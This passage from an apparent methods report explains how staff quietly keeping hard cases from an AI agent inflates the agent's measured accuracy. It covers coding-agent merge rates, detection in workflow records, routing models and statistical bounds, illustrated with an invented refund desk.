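| Performance | 62 | 35% | 207 | 68% |
| All requests, including other kinds | 4,827 | 53.8% | 21,799 | 82.6% |

If developers had kept all bug fixes and performance work for themselves, Devin's merge rate would have been about 58% instead of 53.8%. The increase would have come entirely from excluding those requests, which were 27% of the total, and not from any improvement in the agent. Devin's rate would be about 68% on a mix of nine documentation changes to each bug fix, and about 46% on a mix of nine bug fixes to each documentation change.

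The same routing of bug fixes and performance work to people would raise Codex's merge rate by less than half a percentage point, because maintainers merged its bug fixes about as often as its other work and it did little performance work. An approver therefore can't apply a correction worked out for one agent to another, even if the staff and the work are the same.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* that an agent's overall merge rate may reflect the tasks people assign to it as well as its ability. But the mix of tasks explains almost none of the gap in merge rates between Devin and Codex. If Devin's work had been divided among the task categories in the same proportions as Codex's, its merge rate would still have been about 54%. The categories are broad, though, and Codex may have received easier bug fixes than Devin.

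The choice of which requests to count makes a much bigger difference. Pinna and colleagues kept only 7,156 of the requests. Each had to be closed, come from a project with a permissive licence, and have at least one review or comment from somebody other than its creator. In the full set, Codex's merge rate is almost 40 points above that of GitHub's agent, Copilot (82.6% against 43.0%). In the smaller set, the gap is about 10 points (77.9% against 68.0%). Part of the change probably comes from leaving out open requests, which count as not merged in the full set. Although both figures are correct, a buyer choosing between the two agents would get a very different impression from each.

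Pinna and colleagues also found that an agent's mix of tasks can change within months. Between the early and late parts of the data, the share of new features in Devin's work rose by 9.8 points. Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.8 points a week over the same period, although maintainers merge features less often than documentation. If features are harder, Devin may have improved by more than its merge rate shows. For Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the share of documentation fell by 23 points, but the study had only 139 of its requests. On a refund desk, a change that large between the trial and the promotion would make the trial's score out of date even without hidden routing by staff.

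### A merge is not a correct answer

These calculations treat a merge as a success, but maintainers leave many requests unmerged for reasons that have little to do with the code. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected requests. In 38% of them, no human had meaningfully reviewed the change. Another 23% duplicated work in another request. Only about 22% had a fault in the code, such as failing the project's automatic tests or solving the wrong problem. The sample included similar numbers of requests from each of the five agents, so these shares may not hold for the full set, in which Codex wrote most of the requests. If they did, faulty code would explain why only about 6% of all requests went unmerged, out of 28.5% in total.

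A merge is also weak evidence that the code is right. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6% of all pull requests, and 98.2% of those from Codex, had no review comments. Maintainers may have read the code without commenting, but the data don't show that they did. A company relies on the same kind of evidence when it counts an agent's refund as correct because no one objected.

Later bugs are a better test. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged requests by agents with the same number by people, all from Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is good news about the work that maintainers accepted, but the paper also found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured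 tasks. If those tasks were easier, a similar bug rate would not mean that agents were as reliable as people on the same work.

Pull requests resemble hidden routing in that a developer decides what to give the agent, often with no written rule. The data begin only when somebody opens a request, so they omit the work that developers kept for themselves. They may also omit some of the agents' failures. If developers review an agent's work first and open a request only when they like it, the agent will have a higher merge rate than an equally good one that opens a request every time.

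### The missing before-and-after comparison

These studies document the two conditions that together produce an inflated score. People choose which work an AI gets or keeps, as Alibaba's supervisors and METR's developers did. The same AI also succeeds more often on some work than on other work, as Devin's merge rates show and Claude's success rates by task length suggest. An agent's accuracy is therefore likely to fall if staff have been keeping the work it does badly for themselves and then start giving it that work.

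None of the studies measures that fall. Measuring it would require following one unchanged agent from a period when staff quietly keep hard cases into a period when they don't, and grading its answers the same way in both. Alibaba had the logs for such a comparison but kept its eligibility rule and its supervisors. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* mentions that the payments company Klarna brought people back after replacing most of its customer-service staff with AI, but gives no accuracy figures from before or after. An approver therefore has no typical drop to subtract from an agent's score, and has to work out from the desk's own records which cases the staff kept.

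## Finding hidden routing in workflow records

An agent's log contains only the cases the agent received, so an analyst looking for hidden routing has to start with every case that arrived and subtract the ones in the log. The analyst then looks for signs that staff moved cases, compares the delegated cases with the retained ones, and tests how well a case's features predict which group it is in.

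### Rebuilding the list of arrivals

The list has to come from intake, which on a refund desk means the shared mailbox, the web form, the chat window and the phone system. Each of these usually numbers its own cases, so a customer who fills in the form and then phones about it can appear twice. The analyst needs one identifier per case that works in every system, perhaps a combination of the order number and the customer's account. In *The Last Human Gate*, a study of AI agents that review companies' internal projects, Canale (2026) also asks for a common case identifier, but uses it to count human labour, since an hour that disappears from one department may reappear in another.

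Suppose the refund desk's ticket system shows 9,400 cases for the month and the agent received 7,500 of them, so coverage appears to be about 80%. But the mailbox and phone system show another 600 cases that clerks settled without opening a ticket. With those included, 10,000 cases arrived and coverage was 75%. The 600 are unlikely to be typical, because clerks are more likely to pick up the phone when a case is awkward.

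For each case on the list, the analyst needs these fields:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Arrival time | Puts events in order and shows who was on shift |
| Features known on arrival, such as type, channel, customer history and message text | Allow a like-for-like comparison of delegated and retained cases |
| Every reassignment, with its author and time | Shows who moved the case, and when |
| Agent start | Separates a case the agent never had from a takeover |
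| Draft discarded | Points to an answer that somebody can still grade |
| Takeover | Shows when a human stepped in |
| Final handler | Shows who closed the case |
| Value | Gives coverage by money as well as by number |
| Handling time | Gives a rough sign of difficulty |
| Reopening | Points to a case that looked solved and wasn't |

The type and value used for each case have to be the ones it had on arrival. Many systems overwrite a field when somebody edits it, so a claim that arrived at $2,000 and settled at $300 may be recorded as a $300 claim. If clerks bargain claims down more often than the agent does, the cases the clerks kept will look lower in value than they were.

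*Process mining* is the study of work through the time-stamped events that business software records. According to Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, each event usually has at least an activity, the case it belongs to and a time, while the person who did it is optional. To find hidden routing, it is essential to know who made each reassignment, because otherwise it could be a clerk's choice or an automatic rule.

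A small company may struggle to meet even the minimum requirements for this analysis. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, a study of a medium-sized firm, warns that such firms often have not formally defined how work should flow, and that the data in their systems can be ambiguous. A field called "assigned to" might name the person responsible for a case or the last person who opened it. The analyst has to ask someone who handles the cases which it is before counting anything.

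The company can document an innocent reason for many retained cases. The eligibility rule barred some, the customer asked for a person in others, and the company may have pulled some for a random audit. The analyst should label each retained case with its reason if one is recorded. Cases with no recorded reason are the candidates for hidden routing.

The report to the approver should still include the labelled cases. Canale points out that excluding hard cases after seeing an agent fail on them changes the task being tested, and that a company that narrows an agent's scope must state what it left out.

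### Traces in the event history

The clearest sign of hidden routing is a case reassigned to a person shortly before the agent would have started on it. If the agent picks up each claim ten minutes after it arrives, a clerk who takes one in the eighth minute has routed it away from the agent, whatever the reason. One such case is weak evidence that clerks are picking out hard claims, since the clerk may have been covering for a colleague or may know the customer. But if clerks take 60% of ambiguous claims in those ten minutes and 5% of routine ones, they are almost certainly choosing by content.

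Beerepoot and colleagues used the order of events in this way at a Dutch hospital. Under the hospital's handbook, nurses were supposed to screen patients for malnutrition after admission, but some staff did it earlier to save time on the ward. The researchers searched the records for patients screened between arrival and admission. One patient, for example, arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and entered the ward at 18:24. The equivalent search on the refund desk would find cases that a named clerk took after they arrived and before the agent started on them, where no written rule applied.

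In some set-ups, the agent drafts a reply and a clerk decides whether to send it. A clerk who dislikes the draft can delete it and type a new one. The system may then list the clerk as the only handler and leave the case out of the agent's score. The company should still grade the draft like any other. To find these cases, an analyst can look for drafts that clerks opened but never sent, then compare each one with the reply the clerk sent. If the two are nearly the same, the clerk probably pasted the agent's text into a new message, and the agent lost credit for a good answer. If the decisions differ, the agent's score may be missing a failure.

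Clerks can also move a case to another channel by closing the ticket as "resolved" or "duplicate" and phoning the customer. This looks like a quick success in the ticket system, but the hard part of the case is in the phone records. One sign is a ticket closed without a reply, followed within a day or two by an outgoing call or email to the same customer. The analyst can find these cases only if an identifier links the ticket to the call or email.

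Splitting a case is harder to spot because the agent does get part of it. Suppose a customer writes about a lost parcel and also disputes a charge from last year. The clerk opens a second ticket for the parcel, gives it to the agent, and handles the dispute personally. The agent scores a success on a case it could not have handled in full. Splitting also raises the number of cases, so coverage of this message can appear to be 50% even though the agent saw only the easy half. A typical sign is two tickets for one customer created within minutes of each other, the second by a member of staff. The analyst should rejoin them and count the original message as one case that the agent did not handle in full.

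These searches depend on timestamps, which can be wrong when people enter them by hand. Beerepoot and colleagues found nurses who did a task on time but recorded it later. A clerk who settles five claims by phone in the morning and logs them at 5 p.m. will seem to have taken them over from the agent in the afternoon. Timestamps that software records automatically, such as when an email left the server, are a useful check.

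Workflow records can also omit whole activities. Martin et al. (2024), in *Process mining using EHR data*, watched nurses at a Belgian hospital, compared what they did with what they recorded, and concluded that electronic health records give a highly fragmented and inaccurate view of nursing work. Refund clerks do most of their work on a screen, so their records are probably more complete than nurses' records, but they still omit conversations across the desk about who should take a claim.

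### Comparing the two groups

The simplest test is to compare delegated and retained cases. On the invented refund desk, routine claims make up 89% of delegated cases and 14% of retained ones, while high-value claims make up less than 1% of delegated cases and 38% of retained ones. The average delegated case is worth $68 and the average retained case $815. An approver should look at these figures first, because they are enough, without a statistical model, to show that the clerks are selecting which cases to delegate.

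Handling time can show differences in difficulty that claim type and value miss, since two $100 claims may need very different amounts of work. The most useful times are from before the agent was introduced, when people handled every claim. After that, times for delegated claims and those people kept are no longer comparable, because the time on a delegated claim is mostly the agent's, plus whatever a clerk spends on review. The clerks' pace may also change once the easy claims are gone.

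Current cases have no handling times from before the agent was introduced, so the analyst has to estimate them from similar older cases. Suppose the desk's old records show that clerks needed 6 minutes for a routine claim, 15 for an ambiguous one and 30 for a high-value one. Delegated cases would have taken a person 7.1 minutes on average, and retained cases 19.4. The month's work would have taken 1,700 hours in total. The cases clerks kept make up 25% of the caseload but account for 810 of those hours, or 48%.

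Canale gives the general relationship, which in simplified form is:

retained share of labour = retained share of cases × (average time per retained case ÷ average time per case)

If humans keep 20% of cases and those cases used to take twice the average time, they keep 40% of the original labour hours. If those cases now take 50% longer, perhaps because people have to work out what the agent has already done, that share rises to 60%. These numbers are assumed for illustration, but the formula is exact, and any desk with old handling times can apply it to its own cases.

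Estimating times by type hides any selection *within* a type. To find it, the analyst can compare the clerks' current times with their old ones for the same type. If routine claims took 6 minutes before the agent arrived, and the 350 that clerks still keep take 14, the clerks are probably keeping the slow ones. They may also have slowed down because the queue is shorter. If claims that the eligibility rule has always kept from the agent also take longer than before, a change of pace is the likelier cause.

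Handling time should include only time spent working on a case. A claim that stays open for nine days while the customer looks for a receipt may need four minutes of a clerk's attention. Even an accurate measure of working time shows only which cases are laborious for people, and Belotti and colleagues' tests with addition and counting showed that different things can be hard for AI models. Long handling times among the retained cases are therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the agent would do worse on them.

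### The routing model

When clerks select cases on several features at once, comparing one feature at a time becomes unwieldy. A routing model combines the features to predict how likely humans are to retain each case. To build one, the analyst takes the list of arrivals, removes the cases that the eligibility rule barred, and marks each remaining case 1 if humans retained it and 0 if they delegated it. The analyst then fits a standard model, such as logistic regression, to these labels, using the features known on arrival as predictors.

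The usual measure of how well such a model works is the *c-statistic*, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen retained case a higher probability than a randomly chosen delegated case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance, so it detects no selection. A value of 1 means that it always ranks the retained case higher. In machine learning, the same quantity is known as the area under the ROC curve. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, confirm that the two are equivalent for logistic regression.

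On the refund desk, claim type alone gives a c-statistic of about 0.89. Clerks keep 5% of routine claims, 60% of ambiguous ones and 95% of high-value ones, so the model ranks the types in that order, from least to most likely to be kept. Among all pairs of one kept and one delegated claim, the kept claim has the higher-ranked type in 80.3%. The two have the same type in another 17.8%, and these ties count as half, so the c-statistic is 80.3% plus half of 17.8%, or 89.2%.

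The idea comes from medicine, where researchers build a model to predict a disease using one group of patients and then test it on another. A good result means less if the two groups are almost the same. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposed a "membership model", which predicts which group a patient belongs to from the patient's characteristics. If its predictions are poor, the groups are alike.

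One example is a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which was built on 1,295 patients and tested on three other groups. A membership model, which predicts whether a patient belongs to the original group or the new one, had a c-statistic of 0.56 for the first group, so those patients were much like the original ones. The other two groups differed more, with c-statistics of 0.71 and 0.68. On a refund desk, the two groups to compare are the cases delegated to the agent and the cases retained by humans.

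Debray and colleagues also include the outcome in their model, which is whether each patient had a clot. A refund desk cannot include its outcome, whether the agent was right, because nobody knows that for the retained cases. The routing model therefore compares the groups only on information the desk had when the cases arrived.

An analyst can easily get a misleadingly high c-statistic, most often by including a feature that the system recorded after the routing decision. Retained cases have human replies and a human's name in the "closed by" field, so a model given either one will reach nearly 1.0 without showing anything about how cases were routed. The name of the clerk on shift when the case arrived is a legitimate feature, since it is known for both groups.

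Debray and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which variables go into the model, and that the model may overfit by picking up chance patterns. Overfitting is a serious risk with dozens of features and only a few hundred retained cases. The analyst can guard against it by fitting the model on one month's cases and calculating the c-statistic on the next month's. Simple logistic regression can also miss a habit that depends on a combination of features, such as keeping large claims only when the customer is new. An analyst who suspects such a habit should add the combination to the model as a separate feature.

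There is no agreed c-statistic above which an approver should worry. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) describes membership c-statistics between 0.70 and 0.80 as moderately high and anything above 0.80 as high. By that standard, selection on the refund desk is strong. The retention rates behind the c-statistic are more useful, because they show which kinds of case are missing from the agent's record. An approver who sees a 95% retention rate for high-value claims knows to look at those claims next.

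The analyst can also fit the same model to takeovers, marking each delegated case 1 if a human took it over and 0 if the agent finished it. If the features that predict takeovers also predict which cases clerks keep from the start, the clerks are probably acting on the same doubts at both stages.

### Selection is not difficulty

A high c-statistic shows that staff treat some cases differently from others, but not that the agent would do worse on the ones they keep. All versions of the refund desk in the table have the same agent and the same 10,000 arrivals, and the routing model uses only the type of claim.

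| Cases the clerks keep | c-statistic | Measured accuracy minus full-mix accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth case, whatever its content | 0.50 | 0 points |
| 2,500 routine claims | 0.70 | −2.0 points |
| All high-value claims and 3,400 routine ones | 0.75 | 0 points |
| 350 routine, 1,200 ambiguous and 950 high-value claims | 0.89 | +4.1 points |
| 400 ambiguous and 500 high-value claims | 0.92 | +1.6 points |

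The last desk has the highest c-statistic but less inflation than the desk above it, because its clerks keep only 9% of cases and the c-statistic doesn't account for how many they keep. The c-statistic also doesn't show whether clerks keep the hard cases or the easy ones, so a desk can score 0.70 even if its clerks keep the easy claims and make its agent look worse than it is.

Medical studies show the same thing with real data. Debray and colleagues used the c-statistic to measure how well their model for leg clots separated people with clots from people without. It was 0.79 on the patients they built the model on and fell slightly, to 0.76, on the most similar of the three new groups. On the two dissimilar groups it rose to 0.82 and 0.85. Patients in those two groups varied more in their risk, which makes high-risk and low-risk patients easier to tell apart.

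De Winkel and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 studies of patients who had suffered a type of brain haemorrhage. They left out one study at a time, built a model on the rest to predict how well patients would recover, and tested it on the study they had left out. In the study whose patients differed most from the others, with a membership c-statistic of 0.93, the prediction model still scored 0.74. In one whose patients were fairly similar, with a membership c-statistic of 0.69, it scored only 0.65. These studies had only 60 and 117 patients, so chance could explain much of either result. But across all 14 studies, the correlation between the membership c-statistic and the prediction model's score is close to zero.

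These are prediction models, not agents. Clerks may hold back cases because they expect the agent to fail on them, but the researchers did not hold back patients for that reason.

Nieboer and colleagues show the risk of using one test to answer both questions. They examined a test meant to show whether a prediction model could safely be used on a new group of patients. In simulations where the patients were different and the model's assumptions were also wrong for them, the test raised an alarm in at most 3% of runs. When the patients were less varied but the model was still correct, it raised one in up to 39%. An approver who judges the agent by the c-statistic risks the same confusion. To find out whether the agent would fail on the retained cases, the approver needs its answers on similar cases, which could be obtained by replaying past ones.

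### False alarms

Some cases go to humans for reasons unrelated to their content. Canale mentions random audits, which involve people in cases that are no harder than the rest. Suppose the company sends people a random tenth of the claims that the refund clerks would have delegated. Coverage falls from 75% to 67.5%. The clerks are no more selective than before, though an approver might think they are, and the agent's score is still 4.1 points too high. The c-statistic also falls, from 0.89 to 0.80, because the claims sent to people now include 750 ordinary ones as well as the 2,500 that the clerks chose. Because audits make coverage look worse and selection look weaker, the analyst should remove them before calculating coverage or the c-statistic.

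Staffing gaps can make clerks appear to be selecting cases when they aren't. Suppose clerks delegate every weekday claim, but the company switches the agent off at weekends because nobody is available to approve its actions, and people handle those claims on Monday. A routing model that includes the day of arrival will have a c-statistic of 1.0, even though weekend claims may be no harder than weekday ones. The analyst can check for this by refitting the model on only the hours when the agent was running and a supervisor was present. A shortage of clerks can have the opposite effect, because busy clerks may give the agent claims they would normally keep.

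Differences in how the desk records cases can also look like differences between the cases. Rysstad, Grotle and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, used a membership model to compare two groups of Norwegians on sick leave and got a c-statistic of 0.91, which they took as a sign that the groups were very different. Some of the differences were clearly real, such as the median number of days of sick leave in the previous year, which was 73 in one group and 35 in the other. But 54% of the first group and 13% of the second reported "fear avoidance" (avoiding activity for fear of pain), and the two studies the groups came from had measured it somewhat differently. Differences between the questionnaires may therefore account for part of the 0.91.

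The same thing happens on a refund desk if software categorizes every claim the agent gets, while clerks categorize by hand the claims they keep. Clerks in a hurry choose "Other". The routing model then correctly predicts that humans handle nearly all the "Other" claims, but only because humans use that label. To avoid this, the analyst should have one person or program reclassify all the claims from the customers' original messages, without knowing who handled them.

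### Information that staff have and the record lacks

A low c-statistic can be as misleading as a high one, because the routing model uses only what is in the record and clerks may act on other information. A clerk may remember that a customer threatened legal action on the phone, or may have heard from the warehouse that a pallet went missing. If clerks choose cases for such reasons, and those cases look ordinary in every recorded field, the c-statistic will be close to 0.5 even if the clerks choose carefully.

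Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured the value of such information in radiology. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the image. The history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on the lung suggests pneumonia in a patient with a persistent cough, but cancer is more likely if there is no cough.

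Access to the history brought radiologists' estimates closer to the verdict of a panel of five specialists, by 4.0% on average. The gain was small, but it came from information the AI didn't have. The radiologists' judgements also contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, radiologists working without the AI still gave higher probabilities to patients who had the condition, according to the panel. Some of that difference may come from how they read the image rather than from the history.

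Agarwal and colleagues show that people can have relevant information about a case that the AI cannot use. A clerk with such information could pick out claims the agent would get wrong, and no routing model built only on the agent's inputs would reveal this. The study doesn't show radiologists keeping the AI's likely failures, because they did not decide which cases it would get.

But people don't always use extra information well. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet on average the radiologists did no better when they could see its predictions, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight. Clerks may make a similar mistake and keep claims that the agent would have handled correctly. In that case, hidden routing would be common but would inflate the agent's score less than the clerks think.

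Canale describes two versions of a project file with identical text in all 26 Word documents. One version should pass and the other should go back for more work, because a separate data file records a different result for the supplier checks. A person or an AI with only the Word documents can't be sure of judging both versions correctly. If refund clerks can see a fraud warning that the agent can't, the claims with warnings are like the second version. The analyst should therefore list what clerks can see and the agent can't, and add as much of it as possible to the routing model. If the c-statistic rises sharply when the fraud warning is added, the clerks are using the warning, and after promotion the agent will handle those claims without seeing it unless somebody gives the agent access.

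### Asking the staff

The quickest way to learn what is not in the record is to ask the people who know. Beerepoot and colleagues first used observation and interviews at five Dutch healthcare organisations to find 51 workarounds, meaning deliberate departures from the official procedure. They then chose eight typical ones and traced them in the data of a sixth organisation. They picked workarounds that suited this kind of analysis, so eight out of 51 is not a detection rate. They could find these workarounds in the data because staff elsewhere had already shown them what to look for. They also asked eight nurse representatives at the sixth organisation why nurses used each workaround, which timestamps do not show, and six replied.

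One conversation with a team leader is unlikely to be enough. Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024), in *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, studied how workarounds spread in healthcare and found that workers seem to adopt them to meet their own needs, not because a colleague's discovery catches on. If refund clerks behave the same way, one may keep angry customers, another may keep cases involving a foreign currency, and a third may delegate everything. The analyst should talk to each clerk, or to several if the desk is large, and calculate retention rates for each person's shifts. Differences between clerks can also help the company later estimate how the agent would do on the cases that some of them keep.

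Fifteen minutes with each clerk can be enough if the questions are about real cases. General questions such as "Do you keep the hard ones?" invite a defensive answer, so the analyst should bring ten of the clerk's own recent cases and ask what happened with each. The most useful cases are those the routing model got wrong, mainly claims it predicted the clerk would delegate but the clerk kept, along with a few where the opposite happened. If the clerk says the customer's name was familiar from an earlier dispute, the analyst can look for earlier disputes in the records, add them to the model and check whether they also affect how other clerks route claims. The analyst should also ask which claims clerks like to keep. Developers in METR's study withheld the tasks on which AI helped them most, and a clerk may keep pleasant, easy claims for reasons unrelated to the agent.

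Beerepoot and colleagues caution that people may not reveal all their workarounds in interviews. Refund clerks have particular reasons to hold back, since the agent's promotion may affect their jobs and they may fear a reprimand for admitting that they keep hard claims. When a clerk's account and the records disagree, the analyst should review the cases before deciding which to believe.

The interviews can also change how clerks route claims. Once clerks know that someone is counting the claims they take, they may start delegating more of them or stop recording the ones they keep. The analyst should save a copy of the records before the first interview and analyse the weeks after it separately.

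## Estimating accuracy on all cases before promotion

Workflow records and interviews can show which claims the clerks keep, but not how often the agent would get those claims right. An approver can estimate that rate from the existing record by making assumptions, or can run the agent on some of those claims and grade its answers. The first method below requires the fewest assumptions.

So far, the agent on the invented refund desk has been equally accurate on delegated and retained claims of the same type. Now suppose the clerks also keep the harder claims *within* the ambiguous and high-value types.

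| Type of case | Delegated | Agent's accuracy on delegated cases | Retained | Accuracy the agent would have on retained cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 6,650 | 97% | 350 | 97% |
| Ambiguous | 800 | 80% | 1,200 | 60% |
| High-value | 50 | 70% | 950 | 50% |

The agent would be right on about 1,535 of the 2,500 retained claims, or 61.4%. Its measured accuracy is still 95.0%, but its full-mix accuracy falls to 86.6%, so it would make 1,340 errors a month on the whole queue instead of 910. The approver knows everything in the table except the last column.

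### Bounds that assume nothing about retained cases

At worst, the agent would get every retained claim wrong, and at best it would get them all right. This gives a range for its full-mix accuracy:

lowest possible = coverage × measured accuracy

highest possible = coverage × measured accuracy + (1 − coverage)

On the refund desk, the range runs from 71.3% to 96.3%. Its 25-point width always equals the share of cases that people kept, so a longer trial with the same routing doesn't narrow it.

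Bail courts have the same gap in their records. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to explain why it is hard to evaluate software that predicts such misconduct. Releasing a defendant corresponds to delegating a claim, and misconduct corresponds to an error by the agent.

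*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) calculates these bounds for 595,186 cases in New York City. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. If judges had released everyone, the share committing misconduct would have been between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants. Each range is as wide as the share of defendants that judges detained, which was 23.3% for white defendants and 30.5% for Black defendants.

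Even a wide range can be enough to make some decisions. If the company requires 97% accuracy on the whole queue, the agent fails however well it would do on the retained claims. If the company requires 90%, the approver needs more evidence. On a desk with 98% coverage, the range would be only two points wide and might be all the approver needs.

The bounds are much less useful when cases are weighted by monetary value. Clerks on the refund desk handle the cases that make up about 80% of the total value, so the agent's weighted accuracy could be anywhere from 17.9% to 97.8%.

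### Reweighting the delegated cases

The approver can get a single figure by assuming that delegated claims are a fair guide to retained claims of the same type. The calculation gives each type the weight it has among arriving cases:

full-mix accuracy ≈ sum over types of (type's share of arriving cases × agent's accuracy on delegated cases of that type)

For the refund desk, this is 70% × 97% + 20% × 80% + 10% × 70%, or 90.9%.

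Types become unwieldy when the record has many features, such as the channel, the customer's history and the clerk on shift. The analyst can instead use the routing model, which predicts the chance that humans retain each case. One minus that figure is the chance of delegation, and each delegated case counts for one divided by its chance of delegation:

full-mix accuracy ≈ (1 ÷ number of arriving cases) × sum, over the delegated cases the agent got right, of (1 ÷ chance of delegation)

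A delegated claim that had a 5% chance of being delegated counts as 20 claims, because clerks kept 19 similar claims for each one they delegated.

| Type of case | Chance of delegation | Weight of each case | Right answers in the record | Right answers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 1.05 | 6,450 | 6,790 |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 2.5 | 640 | 1,600 |
| High-value | 5% | 20 | 35 | 700 |

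The last column adds up to 9,090 right answers out of 10,000, which is 90.9% again. The two methods agree exactly here because the routing model uses only the type of claim. They can differ when the routing model uses more features.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state two conditions for this kind of weighting. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome was observed must be unrelated to what the outcome was. On the refund desk, the ambiguous claims that humans keep would have to be no harder for the agent than the ones they delegate. Second, every kind of case must have some real chance of being delegated, a condition called overlap.

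The refund desk doesn't meet the first condition, so the reweighted estimate of the agent's accuracy is still 4.3 points too high. Reweighting removes about half of the 8.4-point inflation, the part that comes from the mix of claim types. The rest remains because the record doesn't include why the clerks kept one ambiguous claim and delegated another. If the clerks give the reason in interviews, such as a fraud warning, the analyst can add it to the routing model and reweight the claims.

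### When overlap fails

Adding features makes the second condition harder to meet. Clerks delegated only 50 high-value claims, and perhaps three of those had a fraud warning. Those three would then have to represent every high-value claim with a warning.

Even without the fraud warning, the refund desk barely has overlap, because the clerks delegated only 50 high-value claims, less than 1% of the delegated cases. Those 50 claims account for about four-fifths of the variance from chance in the weighted estimate. One more mistake on a high-value claim would lower the estimate by 0.2 points, compared with about 0.01 for a routine claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89.5% to 92.3%, which still excludes the true accuracy of 86.6% because the clerks also chose which claims to delegate within each type.

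Overlap fails completely if clerks never delegate a certain kind of claim. Suppose they keep every claim in which the customer threatens to sue. Those claims have no chance of being delegated, so no weighting can make the delegated claims represent them. An analyst who leaves legal threats out of the routing model will still get an accuracy estimate for the whole queue, but it will be based only on claims without such threats. Delegation is all-or-nothing in Huang and colleagues' model, which suggests that such failures could be common.

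De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail on problems like this, even when the record contains every relevant factor. They propose using the experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. On a refund desk, consistency among clerks would show what they think of a claim, not what the agent would do with it.

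The cases that delegated and retained work have in common can show how much of the queue the record covers. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) identify such cases as part of a method for splitting a fall in performance into three parts. They train a classifier to tell two sets of cases apart, then give the most weight to cases it can't confidently place in either set. Applied to the refund desk's delegated and retained claims, their main formula gives a shared mix of 56% routine, 41% ambiguous and 3% high-value claims. High-value claims make up 38% of what the clerks keep, so the record provides little evidence of the agent's accuracy on the claims that matter most.

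### Allowing for some hidden selection

An approver can assume a limit on how far outcomes differ between retained and delegated cases with the same recorded features, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) do in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. A limit of zero treats such cases as alike and gives the reweighted estimate, while setting no limit assumes nothing about the retained cases and gives the widest bounds.

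For the refund desk, let the *hidden gap* be how many points less accurate the agent would be, on average, on retained claims than on delegated claims of the same type. Then:

full-mix accuracy = reweighted estimate − (1 − coverage) × hidden gap

Clerks keep 25% of claims, so every ten points of hidden gap lower the 90.9% by 2.5 points. An approver who thinks the gap is between 0 and 20 points would put accuracy on all claims between 85.9% and 90.9%. The true gap is 17.2 points, which makes the accuracy 86.6%.

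The formula also shows how much hidden selection would change the decision. If the company requires 88% accuracy, the agent passes only if the hidden gap is below 11.6 points. Rambachan and colleagues call this kind of threshold a "breakdown" level. They studied loan applications to an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and calculated how much hidden selection would make that difference disappear.

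The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the limit. If a clerk on the refund desk says "I only keep the ones where the story doesn't add up," that is a reason to suspect a large gap, but it doesn't establish how large.

### Comparing staff who delegate different amounts

If some clerks delegate more than others, the extra cases they delegate show how well the agent handles work that more cautious clerks keep. In a separate hypothetical example, three groups of clerks receive comparable cases.

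| Group | Share of cases delegated | Agent's accuracy on them | Right answers per 100 arriving cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 97% | 58.2 |
| B | 75% | 95% | 71.25 |
| C | 90% | 91% | 81.9 |

Out of every 100 cases, group B delegates 15 more than group A, and the agent gets 13.05 more right, so its accuracy on the added cases is 13.05 ÷ 15, or 87%. Group C delegates another 15, and the agent gets another 10.65 right, so its accuracy on that batch is 71%. As clerks hand over harder work, the agent's accuracy on the added cases falls faster than its average accuracy, which goes from 97% to 95% to 91%.

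Nobody delegates the remaining ten cases in every 100. If we don't know how accurate the agent would be on them, we can only infer from group C's record that full-mix accuracy is between 81.9% and 91.9%. If the agent would be no more accurate on those ten than on the previous batch, where its accuracy was 71%, it would get at most 7.1 of them right, so full-mix accuracy would be at most 89.0%.

The 89.0% limit is safer than extrapolating from the three averages, because three groups are too few to show whether the trend is a straight line or a curve. A straight line extended to 100% delegation gives 89.3%, which would require the agent to get 74% of the last ten cases right, although it got only 71% of the easier batch before them. A curve through the same three points gives 87.2%.

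Arnold and colleagues made this kind of extrapolation with 268 judges, some of whom released over 90% of defendants after adjusting for where and when they worked. They estimated what the misconduct rate would be if judges released everyone. For Black defendants, the estimate was 40.0% with a straight line, 39.4% with a quadratic curve and 43.6% with a line fitted locally to the most lenient judges. The bounds were also narrower for more lenient judges, with half the width at a release rate of 90% as at 80%.

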